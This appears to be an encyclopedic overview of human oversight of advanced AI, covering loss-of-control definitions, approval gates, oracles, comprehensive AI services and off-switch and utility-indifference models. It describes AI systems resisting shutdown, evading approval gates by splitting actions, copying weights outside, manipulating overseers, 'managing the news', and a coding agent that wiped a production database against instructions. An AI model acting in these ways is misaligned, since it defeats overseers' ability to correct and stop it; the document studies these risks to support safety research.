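# Human oversight of advanced AI and the risk of losing control

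## What human oversight and loss of control mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of AI systems by people who have the authority to change what a system does or undo its effects. Examples include a radiologist correcting a scan report written by software and a programmer reading a command before letting a coding agent run it. Unlike a simple chatbot, which only produces text for someone to read, an AI agent uses tools to take actions such as running programs, sending messages and moving money, so its mistakes can do harm before anyone reviews them. Many proposals for safe advanced AI therefore include a human decision layer, made up of people with the power to approve, correct or stop the system's proposed actions before they take effect.

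Human oversight rests on the hope that a flawed AI system will do little damage as long as a competent person can still overrule it. How far that holds depends partly on the system and partly on the people overseeing it, and there are separate terms for each.

### Alignment and corrigibility

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines alignment slightly more broadly. Its definition includes human values and norms, and the intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

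Misalignment can arise during training. Sometimes developers reward a stand-in for what they want, and the system learns the stand-in. In one experiment the report describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. This is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on human evaluators. Sometimes the system draws the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

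Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people. It is separate from having the right goals. A system with the wrong goals could still let people switch it off, and a system with nearly the right goals could resist because a shutdown would get in the way of them. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that nobody should expect corrigibility by default, because most goals are harder to reach under an overseer who might interfere. Even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has an incentive to make itself hard to switch off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Some of the main mathematical results behind this argument falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, so they establish an incentive but not how often real systems would act on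 it.

### Loss of control

The 2025 edition defined a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In the main text of the 2026 edition the ending is different: regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording clearly covers a case in which people know how to recover but only at a ruinous price. (The 2026 glossary still has the old one.)

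Both editions separate active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system itself undermines human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions that are then made too fast, or are too complex or opaque, for anyone to check properly, or people trust the system and stop checking because nobody requires them to. Competition encourages this, since a company or government that delegates more may get ahead of a rival. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 notes that researchers have studied passive loss particularly little. This gap is a problem for a human decision layer because passive loss can happen even when people keep all their formal powers, if they routinely approve decisions without understanding what they are allowing.

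Other definitions are broader. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between definitions with a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the European wording, but not under the stricter definition in the 2025 report, because people easily regained control.

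Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, address the disagreement by distinguishing three degrees of severity. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the standard example is human extinction. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they took from a US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.

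The scheme is useful, but it rests on little evidence. The team found 40 loss of control scenarios in 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They used that same estimate for both severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), so both axes of their chart show one measurement. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the scheme has no obvious place for a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) does allow for that future, because its definition of irrecoverable loss of control includes the lasting marginalisation of humanity as well as extinction.

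Experts disagree widely about how likely any of the severe cases are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they would require a system that is capable of undermining control, has a propensity to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. A human decision layer limits the opportunity by restricting which of the system's actions take effect. It doesn't change the system's capabilities or propensities unless developers also train the system on the reviewers' decisions.

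### What it takes to be in control

Most of these definitions concern control over an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ask what it takes for people to be in control of the things they care about. Their answer is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. (The sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does, so nobody controls the sunrise.)

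One running example is a delivery company. It has to be able to set goals, and to change them when bad weather closes a road. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which somebody finds out where the trucks are, makes a new plan, sends it to the drivers and then checks again. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, known in cybernetics as requisite variety. Finally, the goals of its parts have to be compatible with its own where they interact. For example, a driver's view of when parcels should arrive has to be compatible with the company's, but it doesn't matter to the company whether the driver wants to learn the guitar after work.

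Each requirement can fail while the others hold. Sensors can report late or with a bias, a decision-maker can fail to act, an intervention can come at the wrong time, and subordinate goals can drift. Courts overwhelmed by fake evidence made with AI lose some control over their own work, although no AI system has gained any. Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which rules that keep the drivers in line with the company limit what the drivers can do when something unexpected happens. An approval gate, a point at which an AI system must wait for a person's permission, involves the same trade-off.

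The account is so broad that it would count many ordinary organisational failures as partial losses of control, and it acknowledges that such losses have existed for a long time. That makes it too loose as a definition of the danger from advanced AI, but it works well as a checklist for a human decision layer because it draws attention to the whole loop around the formal power to say no, rather than to that power alone.

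### In, on and over the loop

A person can be in, on or over that loop. If an agent pays a firm's invoices, for example, a person in the loop approves each payment. A person on the loop watches the payments go out and can step in. A person over the loop sets the budget and the rules, then reviews the totals at the end of the month.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in each position a human overseer can take. Approval in the loop gives the most control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the workload is heavy. Watching on the loop preserves speed but depends on vigilance, which fades. Review over the loop can handle large volumes but catches harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining all three according to the stakes, keeping individual approval for actions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

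*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a taxonomy from Baum and Laux, who see these positions as different in kind rather than as points on a scale from strict to lax. A person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, which yields no output without them, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. On this view, oversight proper happens on the loop, and an approver who routinely approves everything provides none. That seems right about routine approval. But an approver who looks at each case and refuses some of them is surely correcting the system too, so the better test is whether the person's judgement ever changes the result.

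*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a different distinction, between control and oversight. It defines control as operational measures, applied before or while a system runs, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight is either retrospective or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs their effects or changes incentives. For the invoice agent, a hard limit on the size of a payment is control and an audit of last month's payments is oversight. The audit can prevent failures only once someone turns its findings into a control. Control requires either limits that engineers can specify in advance or a person who can judge in real time. Engineers can specify such limits for a fuel injector pump much more easily than for a general-purpose agent whose context keeps changing.

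Part of this distinction depends on how the system is described, as Manheim and Homewood concede. A factory with a human inspector at the end of an automated line can be described as a machine plus oversight, or as a single process with a person in the loop. In common usage, "human oversight" covers both functions, and a human decision layer usually includes both.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight and sets out four conditions for a person to do this effectively.

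The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference. Someone with a broken stop button lacks it, as does someone with a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default. The overseer also needs what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not perfectly, to recognise the risk and which action would reduce it. The third requirement is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight is ineffective however good the person is. Lastly, the overseer must have fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software could use the powers of the job to make its results worse.

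Conflicts of interest are a milder and more common version of that last problem. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who has to guard against unfairness but also invite only the strongest candidates. Everyday use of AI agents creates a similar conflict, because the person who most wants a task finished is also responsible for stopping it if necessary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) examines the dual role of users who become overseers when an agent asks for their approval.

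On Sterz and colleagues' account, a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and effective oversight also requires the right intentions. These conditions come in degrees, and the account leaves open how much of each is enough. They can be harder to meet when a system performs well. It is then rational for the overseer to attend to something else, which makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially likely.

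An organisation that ignores these conditions can end up with what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes as an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The paper defines oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

### Measuring the effect on harm

A simple product turns that standard into something one can calculate with:

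expected harm = dangerous actions attempted × share missed or stopped too late × harm per action

The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops in time, and the middle term is one minus that rate. Two hypothetical cases show why the catch rate alone is a poor guide.

Suppose an AI monitor, a second AI system that checks an agent's actions, misses 10% of the dangerous ones, and a person who reviews the same actions misses 80%. Of 1,000 dangerous actions, 100 get past the monitor. If the person's errors are independent of the monitor's, the person catches 20 of those 100, and the combined miss rate is 8%. But the monitor may miss the actions that look harmless, and they may look harmless to the person too. If the person catches none of the 100, the miss rate stays at 10%. The combined rate therefore depends on how often the person catches what the monitor missed, which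 cannot be calculated from their separate miss rates. Engineers call the stacking of safeguards defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* specifies independent layers in its definition, but designers cannot take that independence for granted.

In the other case, a deployer with no reviewer appoints one who catches 20% of dangerous actions. If the workload stays the same, harm falls by a fifth. But having a reviewer reassures the deployer, who now allows the agent 50% more actions, and the dangerous ones grow in proportion. Harm becomes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times what it was. The break-even point is 25% more activity. With a catch rate of 90%, activity could grow to ten times its old level before the benefit disappeared, so the danger lies mainly in overestimating weak reviewers.

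The formula leaves out what is lost when oversight blocks harmless actions. It also relies on counting dangerous actions, but passive loss of control may never appear as a series of separate ones. For strict loss of control, the last term is so large and uncertain that a single miss could outweigh everything else.

Better alignment reduces the number of dangerous actions an AI system attempts, while oversight reduces the share that gets through. An evaluation of any design with a human decision layer should therefore establish whether it lowers the risk that AI systems escape human control, after allowing for what reviewers miss and for the extra activity their presence encourages. It should also establish whether the design solves the alignment problem or only moves it to another part of the system, such as the AI monitor that reviewers rely on or the AI-written summary they use to decide.

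## Designs that keep a human as the decision-maker

Designers can have a person decide before each action, while the AI works, or after receiving an answer from an AI that cannot act. They can also build the person's decision into the AI's own calculation of what to do, or put certain decisions out of its reach. The choice of design affects what the person sees and how much the AI does alone, and every design relies on an assumption about the AI.

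Suppose a research agent at an AI company finds a way to improve its own training data. It proposes to spend three weeks training a successor on the better data and then let the successor take over its job. AI companies are moving in this direction. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" for the transfer of AI research work, its review and finally its decisions to AI agents. They count it as complete once agents develop their own successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorization. Mistakes in this kind of work could be unusually harmful, since a flaw in the agent might pass to the successor, which would then help build the next model.

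### Approval gates on actions or plans

With an approval gate, the research agent may read old experiment logs, write code and draft a training plan, but the computing cluster won't start the run until a person approves.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an AI agent as a system S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions), E is the environment it acts on, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. In their account, such a gate belongs to H, so engineers can add one without retraining the model, and the same model can have very different powers in different harnesses. Their scale of delegated authority runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. At the low end, the research agent writes a memo about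 the successor. In the middle, it runs a small trial that someone has approved and can delete. At the high end, it starts the full run itself.

The agent's tools determine what the person sees. If the agent works through an API, a structured interface between programs, each request names an operation and its details. The gate can then show which dataset the run would use and how many chips it needs, and keep a record. If the agent works through a mouse and keyboard, it produces a series of clicks, and someone has to work out what operation they carry out.

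A person can approve each action or a whole plan. Approving each action lets the person see what is about to happen, but one of many requests to edit a data file reveals little about the successor as a whole. A person who approves a plan sees the whole job once, but the agent then works for three weeks and may run into problems that nobody foresaw. The agent may also keep its access to the cluster after the job is finished, unless the harness withdraws that access. A reasonable compromise is to approve the plan and require fresh approval for any departure from it.

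Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend this kind of involvement for medium and high risks. In one example, software screens candidates for a clinical trial against the eligibility criteria, and a researcher reviews its selections in light of each patient's general health, medical history and other medicines. Their separate category, human-in-command, covers people who keep ultimate authority over an AI system. In their example of it, a researcher approves, modifies or rejects predictions of safety risks in a trial, which looks a lot like another approval gate.

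An approval gate works only if the agent has no way around it. The request must also match what the agent will do, and the harness can help by showing the actual command instead of the agent's description. The agent doesn't have to share the company's goals as long as the person can recognise a bad request. If the request is for a training run, anyone can check the budget, but it is much harder to tell how two million new training examples will affect the successor's behaviour.

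### Supervision with the power to interrupt

Under supervision, the work continues even if the person overseeing it falls asleep, whereas an approval gate would hold it until someone approved. The research agent starts the run, adjusts it and tests the result, while a supervisor watches the spending, the test scores and any alerts from an AI monitor. The supervisor can pause the run, go back to an earlier saved version or withdraw the agent's access.

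Gaube and colleagues describe such an arrangement as two layers. The task layer contains the AI system, its users and the job they are doing. The oversight layer, which often needs dividing further, contains the people who monitor that job and intervene in it. Real-time overseers halt, modify or override single outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers, such as developers, look for patterns across many outputs and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. For the successor, these overseers could be an engineer on shift who can stop the run, a team that compares the new model's behaviour with the old one's over several weeks, and an officer who checks that the company did the safety tests it promised.

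Oversight can also have more or less demanding aims. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, in which a person has to notice inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, in which people correct the system's errors and otherwise rely on it, so that the two together do better than either alone. No engineer could continue the research agent's work at the agent's speed, so handover in that case would mostly mean stopping the work.

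Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend supervision of this kind for low-risk systems. By that standard, a company shouldn't let an agent train its successor under supervision alone. Their example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes the ones it can't handle to a person, such as reports where the cause is in doubt. The software chooses which cases the person looks at, so the design works only if it flags the right ones.

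The AI must not resist interruption or hide reasons to interrupt it, and its work must be slow or reversible enough for an interruption to help. A training run suits this design well because it lasts for weeks and engineers can save copies of the model as it proceeds. Deployment is less suitable because once a successor has copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server, switching it off inside the company doesn't remove that copy.

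### AI that only answers or predicts

A more radical option is to build an AI that has no means of starting a training run, such as an oracle AI, which only answers questions. The company would ask the oracle how to improve the next model, read the answer and do everything else itself. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

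Armstrong and O'Rourke argue in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that most oracles would have a motive to gain influence by giving answers that manipulate their readers. They propose two remedies. The first, a counterfactual oracle, chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. The software sometimes hides the answer from everyone and waits for the true outcome. It scores the oracle only on those occasions, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing a reader. This could work for predicting the successor's score on next month's safety test, because the score comes out even if nobody reads the prediction. It would not work for deciding whether to deploy the successor, because that question has no outcome to score against. The second, a low-bandwidth oracle, can send only a very small amount of information. For example, it might choose among four datasets that people have already checked,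 which leaves little room for manipulation.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to the idea behind oracle AI, which is an agent locked in a box. He argued for tool AI instead in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because it has no stake in where the driver goes. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the existing data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A along with its likely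 consequences and the alternatives.

Karnofsky considered a case close to the successor problem, in which a tool takes part in a process of self-improvement. He suggested that this could work as long as the process stopped after a set number of rounds or at a set level of intelligence and produced another tool. If more data would help, the tool would recommend collecting it and explain why. People could later drop particular checks on data collection, once experience had shown that the process worked. A research tool would therefore print a training plan, and the staff would decide whether to run it. This requires that engineers can separate calculating a plan from carrying it out, and that the calculation has no aims of its own. Researchers at the institute disputed that a safe tool is much easier to build than a safe agent.

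In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) offer a more detailed design, Scientist AI, which they liken to earlier oracles. They argue that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals and can only estimate probabilities. Its world model generates theories that would explain the available data. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability of that answer using all the theories, weighted by how probable they are.

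Several features should keep the system from developing goals. Every question goes to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions. Given the world model, each question has a single correct probability, so the system can't steer events by choosing between equally good answers. Users can ask about a hypothetical world in which nobody sees the answer, much as with the counterfactual oracle. The system also favours short theories. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any evidence comes in, which should heavily penalise a theory that includes a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities and that unexpected forms of agency need more research. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it.

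The company could ask Scientist AI how likely the successor is to tamper with its monitoring, and then decide itself. But Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect. The guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose the rule forbids weakening human oversight. This could mean that nobody may switch off a monitor, or deploy a model whose reasoning the monitors can't follow. If the successor has a 1% chance of violating the rule in the first sense and a 6% chance in the second, its chance of violating at least one is between 6% and 7%, depending on how much the two overlap. With a threshold of 5%, the guardrail blocks the deployment.

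People choose the rule and the threshold in advance. Software then decides most cases but can pass ambiguous or high-risk ones to a person. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get around it. Under the research agent's proposal, a guardrail that is good enough for the agent may be too weak for its more capable successor, so the company would have to upgrade the guardrail first.

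### Comprehensive AI services

In the world that Drexler (2019) describes in *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI research may be divided among separate services rather than done by a single agent. One service suggests better training data, another designs the run, a third tests the result and a fourth looks for faults in the tests. People choose which results to use. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises Drexler's idea of a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service can be superhuman at its task without having any wider purpose.

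Drexler bases this picture on how AI systems are developed. Research and development consists of tasks, and AI can increasingly do them. As it does more of them, AI technology improves faster, until there is a service for almost everything, including developing new services. Together these services can do whatever a single general agent could. Recursive improvement therefore doesn't require an agent that rewrites itself, and Drexler argues that such agents would become less useful even as they became easier to build. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Companies have since built many general-purpose agents, so the prescriptive part now matters more. Drexler returned to the framework in 2023, after large language models arrived, and kept its central claim that general intelligence can be a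 property of a flexible system of services.

People would not have to approve every experiment. Drexler distinguishes between participating in AI research, guiding it and monitoring it, and argues that people can guide and monitor research from outside its central loop without slowing it down. He treats applications that act on the world separately because they raise their own concerns. For the successor, this suggests letting services run experiments freely while people decide whether to deploy the result inside the company.

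The person in this design relies heavily on advice, so what the advisers optimise for matters. If developers reward an advisory service for the results its clients achieve, the service has an incentive to manipulate the clients' decisions. Drexler instead proposes optimising for the results an action would have if the client took it, whether or not the client does. The service can then present several options with their projected benefits, drawbacks and risks. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers with perversely appealing messages. He is more optimistic about strategic decisions, because he thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand them over to AI. Pistillo and colleagues, writing seven years later, expect competitive pressure to push AI companies into handing over their decisions too.

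The services must stay bounded, and they must not collude or behave like an agent once people connect them. Drexler thinks collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt, but he says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study. He also says the framework mitigates the problem of controlling general AI but does not solve it.

### Human judgment inside the system

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different place for the person's decision in 2014. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

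chosen action = the action a that maximises E[rating of a by the person, after long reflection]

E is the expected value, given the information available to the agent. An ordinary goal-directed agent would estimate whether training a successor leads to more research. An approval-directed agent estimates how the head of research would rate starting the training run if she had a month to consider it. If she would want to see the safety tests first, the agent waits for them. She may never review this particular decision, but she rates a sample of others, and the agent learns from those ratings to predict her approval of the rest.

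Christiano hoped that corrigibility would come with this design. If the head of research would disapprove of an agent that hides information or resists shutdown, those actions get low ratings, and the agent avoids them without a separate rule. This requires the agent to predict well what she would approve of on reflection, including in situations unlike any she has rated. It must also care about the rating she would give after honest reflection, because an agent that cared about whatever rating it could get her to give would have a reason to deceive her.

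Some decisions may be too complicated for one person to rate well, even with a month to spare. Christiano's answer is iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model and puts the answers together. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of the new model to tackle harder questions. In symbols, with H for the person and Xₙ for the model after n rounds:

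Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₙ))

In the "amplify" step, a person works with many copies of a model. In the "distill" step, training compresses their joint work into one faster model. If the person has to decide whether to deploy a successor model, they might ask one copy to test whether the successor behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved, and another to look for training examples that reward concealment. Each copy can then split its question into smaller ones. In debate, a related method, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which is meant to help people judge questions that are too hard for them alone.

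In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried iterated amplification on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program stood in for the human, so the experiment showed that the training loop can work but didn't test human judgement. With real people, the method would work only if hard questions could be broken into parts that a person can handle and each round of training preserved what the person endorsed. Like the research agent's proposal, iterated amplification is a procedure for building successors, but in iterated amplification a person helps produce the behaviour that every new model learns.

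### Decisions that no AI may take

In the remaining design, a company lists decisions that only people may make, however capable its AI agents become. Pistillo and colleagues call these non-delegable decisions. They mean choices about whether to go ahead with something when a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to undo. Their suggestions include approving a large training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of AI agents, choosing a saved version of a model as the basis for further development, and shutting down agents or training runs.

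One reason to reserve shutdowns for people is that an agent able to shut down others could presumably use that power against a monitor or an inconvenient safety experiment. But stopping is usually the safe thing to do, and a company that waits for a person before every shutdown will be slower in an emergency. A sensible list might reserve planned shutdowns for people and let software carry out emergency stops.

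Pistillo and colleagues distinguish this authorization from direction-setting, which means choosing what to investigate and which experiments to run. A company could let agents set directions but keep authorization for itself. The research agent could then come up with the idea for a successor, design it, and argue for it. The company would still have to authorize at least the training run and the deployment, and also looser monitoring if the new model couldn't work without it.

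A list like this is a policy, and the company still needs approval gates or other technical limits to enforce it. The AI also must not be able to avoid approval by splitting a large action into smaller ones, for example by running twenty small training jobs that each fall below the size that requires a person's approval. The person usually decides from material that AI agents have prepared, so that material has to be accurate and must not steer the person toward a particular answer.

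Pistillo and colleagues leave it to each company to list the decisions it reserves for humans. They want companies to disclose these lists, partly because it remains unclear which decisions the companies are committed to leaving to humans. They also want companies to report any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway. They suggest testing whether the people in charge use their own judgement by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and measuring how many of the flawed ones those people override.

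A company could combine several of these designs, for instance by reserving deployment for people and asking an oracle for advice about it. Taken singly, they divide up the successor proposal like this:

| Design | What the person decides | What the person sees | What the AI does alone | What must be true of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Whether the run or plan goes ahead | The request or the plan | Prepares the run, then waits | It has no way around the gate, and requests match actions |
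| Supervision | When to step in | Spending, test scores, alerts | Trains and tests the successor | It accepts interruption and doesn't hide problems |
| Oracle, tool or Scientist AI | Everything after the answer | Answers, scored options or probabilities | Calculates | It has no hidden aims and doesn't manipulate readers |
| Scientist AI as guardrail | The safety rule and the risk threshold | Cases the guardrail passes on | Allows or blocks actions | It is at least as capable as the AI it guards |
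| AI services | Which results to use | Options with costs, benefits and risks | Carries out bounded tasks | Services stay bounded and don't collude |
| Approval-directed agent or iterated amplification | Ratings, or how to split up and combine questions | Sample decisions or partial answers | Acts on predicted approval, or answers questions | It predicts reflective approval well, and training preserves what people endorsed |
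| Reserved decisions | Training runs, deployment, weaker monitoring | A proposal, often from an agent | Research and design | It can't reach the same result in pieces, and its proposals are accurate |

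## Formal models of AI systems that defer to a human

The designs in the previous section work only if the AI waits for approval, accepts interruption or has no aims of its own. But an AI with a goal usually has some incentive to avoid being stopped. Researchers have used small mathematical models to work out when such an AI has a reason to leave a person in charge. In these models, the AI picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the AI's own standard. Present language models fit that description only loosely, so the mathematical models are more useful for showing which conditions matter than for predicting what a particular product will do.

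### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can take an action immediately without consulting a person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action has a value U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U, so the robot has to decide based on how likely different values of U are.

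If the person always judges correctly, the options have these expected values:

- acting at once: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring to the person: E[max(U, 0)]

A perfect judge allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0. The average of that larger number can't be below either 0 or the average of U, so deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

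Suppose an agent proposes to merge two customer databases. It believes the merger is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to a human with perfect judgment has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human would stop a bad merger.

The result depends on the robot sharing the person's interests and on the person's decision carrying information about U. If only lightning ever triggered the switch, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

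### Confident systems and fallible overseers

Now suppose the person makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the merger is good or bad. Deferring yields 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e. This beats acting at once only if e is below 1/3, an error rate most reviewers can easily stay under.

An agent that is 99% sure of the +10 sets a much higher standard. Acting at once now yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring wins only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. People who review AI decisions often do worse than that. In general, if G is the expected gain from the good cases and L the expected loss from the bad ones, an agent that would otherwise act defers only when

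e < L / (G + L)

As the agent becomes more confident, L shrinks, and the agent tolerates a lower rate of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that is completely certain has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person.

Acting without deferring to a human is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident agent can use the same calculation and act when it should defer. If the merger has a 20% chance of going wrong and the reviewer errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 6.8 and acting is worth 4, but an agent that wrongly puts the risk at 1% will still act.

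Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × (how closely approval tracks U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or the person is more discerning. A tired reviewer who approves everything would violate the assumption about stakes, but later work doesn't need that assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is imperfect, a robot without uncertainty has no reason to keep its off switch.

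Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot that has little idea what its owner wants is not very useful, and it becomes less useful as the number of actions it has to choose from grows. The game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself. This is a serious limitation for AI systems that can search documents and run their own tests.

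Nobody has shown that current AI systems have the calibrated uncertainty about their own goals that the off-switch theorem requires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents usually treat their goals as settled. It acknowledges a rival view, associated with Paul Christiano, that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility stable. An AI trained this way might defer reliably, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

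### Making an AI indifferent to shutdown

An older approach leaves the agent certain of its goal and changes what it gains from shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

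Rewarding the agent for shutting down is harder than it sounds. If the reward is too low, the agent will pay to keep people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent will pay to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving so badly that the programmers have to press it. Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward so that the two cases always balance. Let N be the agent's utility from normal work and S its utility from shutting down. After an action a, the agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

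f(a) = E[N, given no press, after a] − E[S, given a press, after a]

If the agent expects 100 from its work and 0 from shutting down, f is 100. It then expects 100 whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. Once someone presses the button, f is fixed and the agent can only maximise S, so it shuts down properly.

But the agent is also indifferent to whether shutdown will work. Suppose the research agent from the previous section could spend an hour ensuring that its successor obeys the button. It would lose some N by doing this, and f would compensate it for any loss of S, so it doesn't. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the loss of N and however bad the failure.

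The other flaw is that the agent can raise its expected utility by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news, which Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". This breaks the requirement that the agent shouldn't cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then the coin has landed heads in every case where the button isn't pressed. The agent's expected utility depends only on those cases, so it rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm.

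A newer proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes an agent neutral about how long it runs. The agent prefers one future to another only if both last equally long. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to prolong the game. They learned to collect coins efficiently in games of each length and to choose between lengths more or less at random.

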